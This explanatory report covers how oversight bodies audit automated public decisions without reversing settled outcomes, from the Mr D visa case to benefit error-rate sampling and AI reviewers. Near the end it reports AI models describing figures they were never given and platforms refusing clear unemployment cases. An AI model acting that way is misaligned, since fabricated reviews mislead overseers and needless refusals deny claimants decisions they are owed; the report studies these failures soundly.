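# Auditing past AI decisions: finding errors without reversing settled outcomes

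## Automated decisions, settled outcomes and the bodies that check them

Public bodies use computer systems to grant, refuse, calculate and cancel things people depend on, such as benefit payments, visas and places on a waiting list. An automated decision is one that such a system makes about a person, or that an official makes by adopting the system's output. The system may follow rules written by programmers, or it may be a trained model, which derives patterns from past data. Either kind can make errors, and these often come to light only after the time for an appeal has run out, or after people have spent the money or given up a job. An oversight body is a court, tribunal, ombudsman, public auditor, regulator or internal review unit that checks decisions it did not make. It can flag an error, which means formally finding that the decision was wrong while leaving its outcome in place.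 It can also declare what the correct result would have been, again without changing anything for the person. If it has the power, it can instead undo the decision.

### The case of Mr D

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about Australian federal agencies. Its *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes a complaint about the Department of Home Affairs from a man it calls Mr D.

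Mr D, a foreign citizen living in Australia with his wife and two children, applied for a protection visa, and the department refused him. He went to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, the predecessor of today's Administrative Review Tribunal, which sent his case and his wife's to different divisions and turned down his request for a joint hearing. The General Division set aside the refusal and returned his application to the department to reconsider. Three months later the Migration and Refugee Division did the same for his wife, but said it had no jurisdiction over Mr D because the other division had already dealt with him.

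The department's records included both results, but the entry for the second showed only that a tribunal division had no jurisdiction over Mr D's application, without giving the reason. In October 2023 an automated process acted on that entry and cancelled his bridging visa, the temporary visa he held while his main application was pending. The process applied a clause of the Migration Regulations that ends a bridging visa when the holder's application for review did not meet the legal requirements for making one. Mr D's application had met those requirements and succeeded. The Ombudsman concluded that the cancellation was unlawful.

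The department then had several chances to notice the error. Mr D's lawyer sent it the tribunal's decision and asked for a new bridging visa, but was told that Mr D should apply again. He did, and the department rejected the application, saying he had no valid main application still undecided, which was wrong in fact and in law. It rejected his second application because nobody had revoked the cancellation. That was true, but the Ombudsman called the refusal unreasonable because the department already had the information it needed to see that the cancellation was unlawful. When Mr D complained, the department replied that a decision, once made, "cannot be reviewed", and that he should stop making new complaints. His third application succeeded. By then the family had gone more than two months without its only income, because losing the visa had led to his suspension from work.

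The Ombudsman could not order anything. It made six recommendations: two apologies, advice to Mr D on how to claim under a compensation scheme, quick handling of any claim, a review of how staff record tribunal results, and a review of why the correction took so long and whether the automation had enough safeguards. The department accepted all six.

Separating the system, the decision and the outcome helps here. The system was the chain from the record of a tribunal result to the rule that acted on it. The decision was to cancel Mr D's visa, and the outcome was that he lost the visa and, with it, his income. Repairing one of these does not repair the others. Better record-keeping will protect the next applicant but will not help Mr D. The new visa restored his position from the day it was granted, but according to the Ombudsman, the department never revoked the old cancellation. Revoking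 it would not by itself have replaced his lost wages.

Whether an automated outcome counts as a "decision" is open to argument. The Ombudsman wrote of an unlawful decision, but the department, in its reply, agreed to apologise for an "administrative error" that led to the visa "ceasing". The department's wording has some basis, because under Australia's *Migration Legislation Amendment (2016 Measures No. 5) Regulation 2016* a bridging visa can end a fixed 35 days after the minister refuses the main application, without anyone making a decision that day. Daly's *Accountable Automated Decision-making* discusses *Pintarich*, a tax case in which a majority of the Full Federal Court held that a computer-generated letter was not a decision because no mental process of reaching a conclusion lay behind it. Daly thinks a statute that authorises automation would undercut the court's reasoning. If that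 reasoning holds elsewhere, though, a person could lose a visa or a payment and have nothing that the law recognises as a decision to challenge.

### When an outcome is settled

It was wrong to say that Mr D's case "cannot be reviewed", because the department could have revoked the cancellation itself. But many outcomes cannot be reviewed. An outcome is settled when ordinary appeal can no longer change it, or when people have already acted on it.

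Whether a decision can still be appealed depends mostly on deadlines and on which bodies still have the power to act. According to the Administrative Review Tribunal's *Handbook of ART Legal Procedure* (2025), the tribunal must dismiss an application if the decision is not one it may review, including when the applicant has no stake in the decision or applies late and gets no extension. Migration cases are subject to separate conditions in the Migration Act. If no statute sets a deadline, the tribunal must still dismiss an application that took unreasonably long, unless special circumstances justify a review. Once the tribunal has made its decision on review, it is *functus officio*, meaning it has used up its power in the case.

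In England, a claim for judicial review, in which a court tests whether official action was lawful, must be filed promptly and within three months at the latest, though the court can extend the time. In his lecture *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025), a Justice of the UK Supreme Court, argued that this limit may be nearly impossible to meet for people challenging an opaque system, because they need much longer to gather evidence of how it works. He wanted courts to extend time more readily in such cases. The difficulty starts earlier than he described, because someone who receives a refusal letter may not know within three months that a computer was involved.

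Some outcomes are also more settled than others. The Queensland Law Handbook (2024) says that after the tribunal has ruled on a migration case, the minister can still substitute a decision more favourable to the applicant. Many of the rules that make decisions final allow similar exceptions, usually at the discretion of the authority that made the error.

The passage of time makes outcomes even more final. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2018 notice, *Ombudsman releases report into immigration detention notification refusal error*, concerned a man whom the authorities detained for nearly four years while he still held a visa, because the department had notified him of a refusal incorrectly. An agency can admit such an error and pay compensation, but no review can give back the time he spent in detention.

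### Coded rules and trained models

The Ombudsman's account of Mr D's case describes a coded rule applied to an incomplete record, and nothing in it involves machine learning. Most well-documented failures are similar, so they are only a partial guide to trained models, which governments have also begun to use.

Among Sales's British examples is the Department for Work and Pensions, which has used an opaque algorithm to choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, to investigate. Another is local councils, which have used algorithms that outsiders find hard to scrutinise in decisions on transport, shared housing and children's social care. He classed these as black boxes without saying how each works. His sources for them date from 2021 and 2020, so they are better evidence that such tools have been used in public decisions than of which tools are in use now. The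 doctoral thesis *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in UK Administrative Justice* (Alshehri, 2025) adds the Home Office's automatic voice recognition system. Engineers generally build voice recognition by training models rather than writing rules.

Government bodies are preparing to use AI much more. Sales cited a 2024 survey by the National Audit Office, the UK's public auditor, which found that AI was not yet widely used in government bodies but that 70% of them were piloting or planning it. He also quoted an October 2025 ministerial announcement of a plan to explore using AI to help officials with housing applications, which typically run to 4,000 pages. Reading documents that long is a natural use for a language model.

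Outsiders often can't tell which kind of system an agency has. After the Mr D report, Australia's Home Affairs department confirmed that it uses computer-assisted processing for student visas, as The Koala News reported in *Home Affairs confirms computer assisted processing used in student visa system*. That phrase could describe either a simple form-checker or a trained model. The difference affects how an overseer can check a decision. With coded rules, the overseer can correct the record, run the rules again and see what should have happened. Running a trained model again on the same data will generally produce the same output, which is no evidence that the output was right.

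### Kinds of error

Some automated decisions are wrong because the rules programmed into the system misstate the law. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised overpayment debts against social security recipients, and Allars (2024), in *Automated Decision-Making and Review of Administrative Decisions*, argued that the harm came from the unlawful policy that people had put into the system rather than from automation itself. Allars attributed Robodebt to deliberate and persistent human choices, but such errors can also be unintentional. In the United States, according to scholars in an essay excerpted on The Living Library, programmers at private contractors distorted policy when they turned it into code because they had no training in law. An error of this kind affects every case to which the rule applies, so an auditor who finds it in one case can, in principle, identify all the others.

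Wrong or incomplete data, as in Mr D's case, tends to affect scattered cases. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine that a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its system puts her debt-to-income ratio too high. The cause might be a clerical slip or an outdated record. It might also be a faulty formula, in which case other applicants will have the same problem. They propose showing people what the file contains, asking whether it is right, and rerunning the application if it is not. That works well when somebody asks at the time, but years later the person may no longer have the payslips.

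A wrong prediction is harder to prove. Huang and Grote's example is a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue from lifestyle and basic health history. It rates Yaojun, who is vegan, as high risk. The pattern behind this is generally sound, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, and patients with that condition tend to have too much iron. If the model is right 95% of the time, he has to show that he probably belongs to the other 5%, which takes medical knowledge that most patients lack. Later events alone do not prove an error either, because a model that gave a claimant a 70% risk of something that never happened may still have made a good prediction.

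Sometimes the fault is that nobody exercised a discretion. Where the law gives an official a choice, the official must consider the individual case and be ready to depart from policy. Sales warned that officials may come to rely on an algorithm's result without thinking, and he doubted that AI is currently well suited to evaluative questions such as whether someone is of good character. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* that Australian agencies had made a similar error when their systems cancelled job seekers' payments without the oversight that the law required. In such cases, the file will not show whether a careful official would have made the same decision, because nobody exercised the discretion.

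Bias may not be visible in any single case. Sales thought that an opaque system might have to make a substantial number of decisions before anyone could see the pattern. He mentioned a Home Office tool that gave visa applications risk ratings. According to campaigners who had opposed the tool, the department agreed in 2020 to stop using it. Individuals can sometimes prove discrimination on their own, if they can learn what the model would have done had they been of another race or sex. Huang and Grote point out that the number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of protected characteristics. For example, an applicant might have failed even as a white woman or as a man of her own race, yet have got an interview as a white man. They also distinguish individual claims from statistical ones, since a model can treat groups evenly overall and still discriminate against one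 person, or harm a group without harming every member of it.

Real cases mix these categories and usually involve people as well. In Mr D's case, the faulty record caused harm within an automated process, but the two months of delay came from staff who treated the machine's result as fact. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Righting Wrongful Detention* makes a similar criticism of the same department over wrongful detention, describing a mindset that places "undue trust in historical decisions".

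### What each overseer can do

Alshehri, following an earlier typology, sorts administrative wrongs into illegality, maladministration and substantive mistake. Roughly, courts deal with illegality and ombudsmen with maladministration, while tribunals can also correct substantive mistakes. These bodies therefore have different powers over a decision. Besides flagging an error or declaring the correct result, an overseer may be able to reopen a decision, which means sending it back to be made again with the result left open, or replace it with its own.

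| Oversight body | Flag | Declare a correct result | Reopen | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court (judicial review) | Yes, if unlawful | Seldom; it does not usually judge the merits | Yes, the usual course | Rarely |
| Tribunal | Yes | Not separately; its answer takes effect | Yes | Yes |
| Ombudsman | Yes | Yes, as an opinion | Can only recommend it | No |
| Public auditor | Yes, mostly for systems and samples | Sometimes, for sampled cases | Can only recommend it | No |
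| Regulator | Yes, within its field | Depends on its statute | Depends on its statute | Rarely |
| Internal reviewer | Yes | Yes | Usually | Usually |

The table simplifies, and the entries for auditors and regulators vary most from one country and statute to another.

A court on judicial review asks whether the procedure was fair, whether the authority stayed within its legal powers and whether the result fell within the range of reasonable responses. It can quash an unlawful decision with retroactive effect. In migration matters, according to AustLII's *Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship*, a court that finds an error of law will usually send the case back to the decision-maker. The same official may then lawfully reach the same result. Alshehri notes that English courts set no deadline for the second decision, so it can take months or even years.

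Tribunals take the place of the original decision-maker and look for the "correct or preferable" decision, a phrase from a 1979 Australian judgment cited in Hearsay. Section 105 of the Administrative Review Tribunal Act, as set out in Hall & Wilcox's *Decision-making powers in the Administrative Review Tribunal*, lets the tribunal affirm, vary or revoke a decision. If the tribunal revokes the decision, it either substitutes a new one or sends the matter back.

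The Ombudsman's position is unusual, and the closest to the subject of this report, because it has about as wide a power as any overseer to say what was wrong but no power to put it right. Under section 15 of the *Ombudsman Act 1976*, it can find that an action was contrary to law, unreasonable, based on a mistake of law or fact, or simply wrong in all the circumstances. It can make an adverse finding even where the agency followed the law correctly, if the law itself is unjust. It may report that a decision "should be cancelled or varied", but the report goes to the agency, with a copy to the minister, and the agency remains free to disagree. In Mr D's case, the Ombudsman went some way towards declaring the correct result by writing that the department should have revoked the cancellation. In practice, it could offer him only an apology and directions to a compensation scheme. The Commonwealth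 Ombudsman's *Financial Remedies for Government wrongs* later found that agencies were administering this type of remedy in a "defensive, passive, secretive" way.

### How an audit differs from an appeal

An appeal starts when a person who has lost something objects. It concerns the decision made about that person, and is available only if a statute makes that kind of decision reviewable. Australia's federal tribunal, for example, has no general power of review, according to its guidance on the freedom-of-information site Right to Know. The purpose of an appeal is to reach the right result in that case.

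An overseer can start an audit without waiting for a complaint. According to AustLII's *Complaining about Commonwealth Decision Making*, the Ombudsman may investigate on its "own motion", and typically does so where it suspects a systemic problem. The inquiry into job seekers' payments began this way. An audit can cover everything a system decided over a period, or a sample of it, including cases where nobody complained. Complaints alone are a skewed sample, because people who are ill or who trust the letter they received often do not appeal, and hardly anyone appeals against a mistake in their own favour. An audit also has a different purpose from an appeal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman describes its role in *Disagreement with a visa decision made by the Department of Home Affairs* as improving administration across agencies, and says that it will generally leave a dispute alone if the tribunal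 could review it.

The distinction between reviewing one person's case and reviewing general procedures is not always clear. Mr D's case began as a complaint about his own visa, but two of the six recommendations were about procedures that affect everybody.

Huang and Grote make much the same distinction for machine learning, between justifying the use of a model for a whole population and contesting its decision about one person. Justification rests on the model's track record, which experts assess, and the institution has the burden of showing that the model is reliable. When a single decision is contested, the burden falls on a layperson, and the institution may prefer not to find the error. They also distinguish two standards of evidence, one for triggering a review and a higher one for overturning the decision. A flag on a settled outcome doesn't fit either standard well, because the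 overseer has gone well beyond suspecting an error but overturns nothing.

Courts have trouble auditing automated decisions. English judicial review is mainly concerned with justice in individual cases, and Sales observed that the Administrative Court has no formal process for jointly examining claims that involve the same algorithm. Some writers want courts to review whole systems for unfairness, but Sales urged caution, citing a 2021 judgment in which the Supreme Court warned that courts are not well equipped for the statistical analysis this would require. He preferred pilot cases and group litigation, and suggested that an authority should have to explain how its system operates when there are signs of a systemic fault. He has also raised the idea of a specialist commission with the expertise to examine code.

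Appeals can miss unfairness in the Universal Credit algorithm, which selects claimants for investigation. A selected claimant has not yet received a refusal or a debt, and so may have nothing to appeal against. Someone would need access to all of the algorithm's selections to find out whether it selects unfairly.

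## How auditors find wrong decisions after the fact

An auditor with access to all of a system's decisions must choose which ones to examine, and then needs a way to tell whether each was wrong. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, offers advice on both in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Recommendation 2021-10, 2021). The recommendation covers the checks that agencies run on their own rulings. These checks are not mainly meant to correct individual cases, and people cannot use them to attack a ruling indirectly. An agency may therefore find an error and leave the outcome alone, although ACUS suggests that it consider telling officials who can correct the error.

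### Rerunning a case

The most direct way to check an automated decision is to run it again. The auditor feeds the inputs the system held that day into the version of the software then in use, and compares the new output with the recorded one. If the two differ, something happened outside the rules. Perhaps an official overrode the result, or data went missing between databases. If they match, the auditor has learnt only that the system worked as its programmers built it.

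An auditor usually learns more by correcting the records or the software before rerunning a decision. Rerunning Mr D's case with an accurate record of the tribunal's decision would show whether the process still cancelled his visa. If the software misstated a rule, correcting it and rerunning the old records shows whom the error affected. A computer can do this for a whole caseload, so the auditor can name the people affected instead of estimating their number.

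Rerunning a case through the same code won't reveal a misstated rule. To find one, either a lawyer must read the code against the statute, or the auditor must write a separate version of the rules and look for cases where the two versions disagree. Rerunning also can't reveal facts that nobody recorded, or how an official would have used discretion that nobody exercised. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same input. A mismatch with the original decision is then weak evidence of an error, and the auditor would have to run the case many times and report how often each result came up.

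Auditors can do none of this unless the agency kept the right records. ACUS recommends storing who worked on each case, its procedural history, and the issues and how the agency resolved them. That list suits human decisions better than automated ones because it covers software versions only by implication, under other data the agency finds helpful. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" recording the purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions of each AI system they use in an administrative action. The need is considerable, as US federal agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI. But if an agency rents its model from a company that later withdraws it, the auditor may know from the dossier exactly which version made the decision and still be unable to run it.

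### Deciding a random sample again

People can also decide some of the cases afresh. If the auditor picks the cases at random, the share of wrong decisions in the sample estimates the share in the whole caseload. Appeals are too skewed a sample to give this estimate. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), the report written for ACUS before it made its recommendation, cites research on the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on claims for veterans' benefits. The research found that decisions nobody had appealed contained errors about as often as decisions overall.

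Reviewers should not see the original result, because they may defer to it. *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on healthcare paperwork, used this kind of blind review on 60 pieces of work that an AI judge had marked, half as successes and half as failures. Two people reviewed each piece without knowing the AI's verdict or its reasons. They disagreed with each other on four of the 60, even though the tasks were fairly well defined, and 93.3% of the individual human verdicts matched the AI's.

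Legal judgments leave much more room for disagreement. Ho and colleagues mention two judges in the same Social Security hearing office who dealt with the same population of claimants. One granted 89% of claims and the other 19%. A reviewer who reaches a different result has therefore not necessarily found an error, and the audit needs a standard for how much leeway to give the original decision. Some agencies ask reviewers to predict whether an appeal body would overturn it. This gives reviewers an external reference point, but it can miss decisions that reached the right result for the wrong reasons, and reviewers may relax the standard under pressure to report high accuracy. Ho and colleagues suggest comparing the later outcomes of reviewed and unreviewed decisions. If appeal bodies send back decisions that passed review just as often as the rest, the review is probably catching few errors.

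Reviewers who decide a case afresh can find most of the errors that rerunning the system misses, if they have enough freedom. They can find facts missing from the file if they are allowed to interview people, and misstatements of the law if they apply the statute rather than the agency's manual. They can also say how they would have exercised discretion, but another careful official might have decided differently.

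Random sampling is poor at finding rare faults. If a programming error affects 50 decisions out of 100,000, a random sample of 400 has about an 18% chance of including any of them. A stratified sample improves the odds by taking more cases from categories where the auditor expects errors. The auditor must then weight the results to get an overall error rate. ACUS warns that this approach can systematically miss some types of problem. The auditor must choose the categories in advance, and an unexpected fault may lie outside them.

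### Reviewing suspicious cases

Targeted review starts from a sign that something is wrong. The Social Security Administration, which runs the main US disability benefits, has developed this method further than most agencies. According to Ho and colleagues, its appeals body listed 156 specific errors and gave each a code so that staff could record why they sent a case back. The agency used this data to make "heat maps" of the issues and offices with high error rates. When a judge's cases are sent back unusually often for the same reason, a team examines that judge's decisions in depth. Sometimes the team finds that the policy itself is ambiguous.

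Reviewing suspicious decisions is an efficient way to find more errors of a kind the auditor already suspects, but it cannot show how common errors are. If 30 of 50 suspicious decisions turn out to be wrong, the auditor still doesn't know how many of the normal-looking decisions are wrong. The choice of target can also bias the results. In the early 1980s, the Social Security Administration's Bellmon Review initially concentrated on judges who were especially inclined to grant benefits. A review like that can uncover many wrongful grants and hardly any wrongful refusals. The Bellmon Review led to litigation and a political backlash that ended the programme.

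Auditors can use statistical models to choose which decisions to check. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated this approach for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. A risk model trained on cases that auditors have already checked ranks new cases by how likely they are to contain a payment error. The simulated checks take place before payment, but auditors could rank past decisions in the same way. The ranking does not show what is wrong with a case, and a high-risk case may contain no error. A model trained on known errors is also unlikely to be much help in finding new kinds.

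### Changing one input to see whether the result flips

In a counterfactual test, the auditor reruns a decision after changing something about the person. If the result flips, that characteristic made the difference. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, developed a version for software that screens job applicants, which would work on any system that compares a score with a threshold. The auditor separates the inputs that the system may properly use, such as education, from protected characteristics and their close substitutes. If s(x) is the applicant's score, and s(x′) is the score after setting the protected inputs to the values of the favoured group, the shift is:

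Δ = s(x) − s(x′)

The test flags the decision if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A small shift in score near the threshold can change the decision when a large shift far below it would not. For this reason, Barach's earlier method of ranking decisions by how much of the score came from protected inputs did worse than chance at finding decisions where the scores crossed the threshold.

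Barach trained a simple statistical model on US census records, treating an income above $50,000 as passing the screening. The protected inputs changed 8.0% of the model's decisions, but only 0.9% of all decisions were rejections that would otherwise have been acceptances. The other changes were for people who passed but would have failed without those inputs, so they would have no reason to complain. One rejected applicant scored 28.1 but would have scored 66.3 without the protected inputs. In the explanation of this result, sex, age and race account for only about 21.5 points of the difference. The explanation relies on a linear approximation of the model, so the total change in score is better evidence than the breakdown by characteristic.

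The test can help an auditor choose which decisions to review. Reviewing the 1% of decisions with the largest shifts found half of the harmed applicants, but finding 80% of them required reviewing 34% of all decisions. These figures measure how well the size of the shift predicts a flip, not how well the test detects discrimination, because Barach defines a biased decision as one that flips.

The test misses discrimination that occurs through an input the auditor treats as legitimate. When Barach reversed every flagged decision, women's acceptance rate rose from about 8% to 45% of men's, still far below the 80% that US regulators use as a rule of thumb. Education and working hours, which the auditor treated as legitimate, were correlated with sex. The test also describes only how the model behaves, not what would have happened to a real applicant of another sex, whose education and career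 might have been different. It does not check whether the data were true or the rule was lawful. Barach tested it on two public datasets using models he had trained himself, so its performance on a government system is not yet known.

### Unemployment benefits: an audit that records errors it cannot correct

US states run unemployment insurance under federal supervision, and each has a Benefit Accuracy Measurement (BAM) unit that audits a random sample of decisions. The programme grew out of a 1979–80 study of six metropolitan areas that found far more payment errors than earlier reports had suggested. It became compulsory in 1987 and began auditing refusals in 2001. Its method suits automated decisions, although it does not specifically target them, because investigators check whether the result was right regardless of who or what produced it.

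The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement State Operations Handbook* (2009) sets out the procedure. Every week, a computer program draws random samples from paid claims and from three types of denial. Monetary denials depend on the claimant's past earnings, separation denials on how the job ended, and non-separation denials on other conditions, such as being available for work. States had been sampling between 360 and 480 paid claims a year since 1995. For each sampled paid claim, the investigator examines one week of benefit (the "key week") and contacts the claimant, employers and others to verify the facts. These checks can uncover facts missing from the file, such as undeclared earnings.

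The BAM unit must be independent of the staff whose work it checks. Its investigators may review only the cases the program selected. They can't follow tips as fraud investigators can, because adding suspicious cases would distort the error rate. Their findings must also follow the state's official rules and written policies, which makes results comparable within a state. But a payment made correctly under an unlawful policy could be counted as accurate, so an audit under these rules might not have exposed Robodebt.

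BAM does more than produce statistics. If investigators find an error, the U.S. Department of Labor requires the state to take official action, such as making an extra payment or establishing an overpayment, unless finality or a similar rule forbids it. The parties can appeal against the new determination. When a rule does forbid action, the investigator still records the error, using codes that include these:

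| Code | What the investigator found | Why the payment stands |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The claimant received too much | Finality rules |
| 21 | The claimant received too little | Finality rules |
| 14 | The claimant received too much | The state had to give a formal warning about job searching first |
| 15 | The claimant received too much | Some other rule |
| 22 | The claimant received too little | Some other rule |

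Investigators also enter the amount that the claimant should have received. The handbook tells them to include errors in payments that are "technically proper", with exceptions such as code 14 and some overpayments caused by another state's agency. Suppose a state paid $400 for a week when the right amount was $340, and it is too late to reopen the decision. The investigator enters code 13, an error of $60 and a correct payment of $340. The claimant keeps the $400. In the terms used here, the file contains both a flag and a declared correct result, and the outcome does not change. (Whether the $60 should count in the state's published error rate is a separate question.)

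If an appeal body reverses a correction that the BAM unit made, the unit can also use a code to record that it still considers the original payment wrong. Other codes show whether the agency had enough documents to identify the problem but failed to resolve it, or could not have detected it through normal procedures. An overseer can then say that a payment was wrong without implying that an official was careless.

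### Food assistance: the SNAP payment error rate

SNAP's quality control also begins with a random sample. Each month, state auditors select households that receive benefits, re-examine their files, interview them again and work out what they should have received. The payment error rate is overpayments plus underpayments, as a percentage of all benefits paid, so the two kinds of error do not cancel out. If ten households receive $200 each, when one should have received $100 and another $300, the state has spent the right total but has an error rate of 10%.

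*What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026) explains what this figure leaves out. It was published by the American Public Human Services Association, which works with the state agencies that run such programmes. Each state reviews about 1,000 cases a year, and auditors disregard payment differences of $58 or less. The rate excludes refusals, so wrongly turning a household away does not affect it. Federal rules require states to review refusals in a separate sample with its own error rate.

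The error rate compares what a household received with what a thorough investigation later shows it should have received. An error in this sense does not mean that someone made a mistake at the time. Auditors may review a case months later, with information that was not available when the agency set the benefit, and they can spend far longer on it than the caseworker did.

Chohlas-Wood explains that from October 2027, a state with an error rate of 6% or more will pay at least 5% of the cost of its benefits. Some states could owe more than a billion dollars a year. Because refusals don't count toward this rate, a state could in principle lower it by refusing people whose entitlement is hard to calculate, even if many of them qualify.

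What happens to the sampled households is less clear than in BAM. APHSA lists overpayment recovery as a separate system from quality control and does not say in its guide what a state must do when a household's payment turns out to be wrong. The guide also mentions no code for errors that finality prevents a state from correcting. The public records that Chohlas-Wood used show which part of a case was wrong and why, such as a caseworker entering the household's wages incorrectly. For an overseer that must leave outcomes unchanged, BAM is the better-documented model because its investigators must record whether a rule prevented correction.

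### From 24 flags to an error rate

Suppose an agency made 100,000 automated decisions in a year. An auditor samples 400 at random, and reviewers decide them again and flag 24 as wrong, a rate of 6%. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for variation between samples, runs from about 4.1% to 8.8%. This suggests that reviewers would flag roughly 4,100 to 8,800 of the year's decisions. The auditor has identified only 24 of these, and the rest are among the 99,600 decisions that nobody has reviewed.

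Reviewers make mistakes too. Their sensitivity is the share of wrong decisions that they flag, and their specificity is the share of correct decisions that they leave unflagged. The flags therefore consist of wrong decisions that reviewers caught and correct decisions that they flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in the same way:

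true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, the true error rate is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), or 0.03 / 0.87, which is about 3.4%. About 14 of the 400 decisions in the sample were therefore wrong. Reviewers would catch about 12 of those and would also flag 3% of the 386 correct decisions, which is about another 12. Nearly half of the flags are mistaken because there are so many correct decisions that even a low rate of false alarms produces about as many flags as the real errors do.

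The result depends heavily on specificity:

| Specificity | Estimated true error rate | Mistaken flags among the 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.7% | None |
| 99% | 5.6% | About 4 |
| 97% | 3.4% | About 12 |
| 94% | 0% | All 24 |

An auditor also has to measure these accuracy figures, usually by giving reviewers a calibration set of cases whose right answers are already known. If reviewers wrongly flag 3 of 100 correct decisions, the best estimate of their specificity is 97%, but the 95% interval runs from about 91.5% to 99%, which includes the 94% at which every flag would be a mistake. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for this additional uncertainty, and a way to choose calibration cases that makes the interval narrower. The formula also assumes that reviewers are equally accurate on every case, but they probably do worse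 on hard ones.

An overseer that only wants the error rate doesn't need to remove mistaken flags, since the formula corrects for them. But if it intends to tell 24 people that their decisions were wrong, it needs to find the mistaken flags first, and it could have a second reviewer check the flagged cases. If the second reviewer is as accurate as the first and their mistakes are unrelated, the second would on average confirm about 11 of the 12 real errors and fewer than one of the mistaken flags. In practice, a confusing file may mislead both reviewers, so the improvement would be smaller.

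### When a refusal hides the answer

All this assumes that someone can establish the right answer. They often can when a refusal rested on facts that already existed. For example, whether a worker resigned or was fired does not depend on whether the state then paid her benefits, so an investigator can check a denial much as they would check a payment.

Refusals based on predictions are harder to audit. Suppose an immigration authority refuses visas to applicants who a model predicts will overstay. It admits 900 of 1,000 applicants, and 18 of them overstay. The authority knows that 2% of the people it admitted overstayed, but it can't calculate how many of its refusals were wrong, because the other 100 people never had a chance to leave on time. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the known outcome of a past case, and here the authority's own decisions determine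 which cases have one. The problem also arises when an algorithm chooses which benefit claims to investigate, since investigators rarely discover fraud in claims they did not examine. A new model trained on such records will have the same gap in its data. SNAP's payment error data avoid part of the problem because auditors check recipients at random, but they still exclude applicants the state refused.

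The legal scholars David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho have proposed a partial solution called prospective benchmarking. The agency reserves a random share of new cases for people to decide without the system's help, then compares the results with those of the automated process. Because the selection is random, neither group should have systematically easier cases. The agency can also run the system on the reserved cases without acting on its output. Suppose the system would have refused 100 of these applicants, and officials approve 40 of them. If 36 of the 40 leave on time, the system would have kept out at least 36 people who obeyed the rules. The agency still doesn't know how the 60 applicants whom officials also refused would have behaved. It can't assume they would have done as well, because the officials presumably approved the most promising applicants.

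Human decisions are only a benchmark here, and they can be wrong. The agency has to set up the reserve while the system is in use, because an overseer can't create it years later. The reserve shows how often the system goes wrong, but it doesn't identify which past refusals were wrong.

### AI systems as reviewers

Having people decide hundreds of old cases again is expensive. A language model could read all 100,000, but whether it would find the errors depends on the task. Models do well at comparing texts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4 at 87.1% sensitivity and 96.8% specificity, close to the figures in the worked example. However, the model was judging whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same point, not looking for errors, and the test used 164 pairs that people had already classified.

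In content moderation, where reviewers apply a written policy to large numbers of posts, AI comes close to human performance. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) compared models with a single review by a trained professional, using experts' judgments as the right answers. The best individual models were modestly worse than the professional. A majority vote of three models made up most of the difference, because when only one model made a mistake, the other two could outvote it.

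Legal analysis has proved harder. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for the Polish body that hears public procurement appeals. GPT-4.1 was more than 97% accurate at extracting formal information such as dates and parties, but the models averaged below 40% on substantive analysis. This suggests that models are useful for checking whether a decision used the right date or wage figure, but much less useful for judging whether it applied the law properly. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, so the gap may have narrowed.

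AI reviewers may miss most errors that nobody has pointed out to them. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 research manuscripts and asked two models to review them. The models detected 12.1% of the errors, or 22.2% when Alharbi added a sentence instructing them to verify what they read. When they received only the text of a paper, half of their reviews described figures they had not been given. Both were open models less capable than the best current systems, and reviewing research papers differs from auditing benefit files. Still, the result shows that a fluent review is poor evidence that the reviewer checked anything.

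Low sensitivity also makes the correction formula less reliable. If a reviewer with a sensitivity of 22% and a specificity of 97% flags 6% of decisions, the estimated true rate is about 16%. If the specificity is really 96% or 98%, the estimate becomes 11% or 20%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction is unstable when its denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is small. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which an AI judge monitoring a commercial service caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns and reported no defects on one system. A near-zero flag rate from such a judge is almost no help in estimating the number of errors.

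The closest test to benefit decisions involved unemployment claims in Colorado. For *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) worked with the state's labour department to write cases that were clearly eligible, clearly ineligible, or missing a fact needed to decide. They gave four leading AI platforms the relevant law and state guidance. On the incomplete cases, the platforms averaged only 15% accuracy because they usually decided anyway. More elaborate instructions made them more cautious, but they also refused to decide clear cases. Overall accuracy rose to 89% when the researchers made the system list the legal requirements and identify any missing facts before reaching a conclusion.

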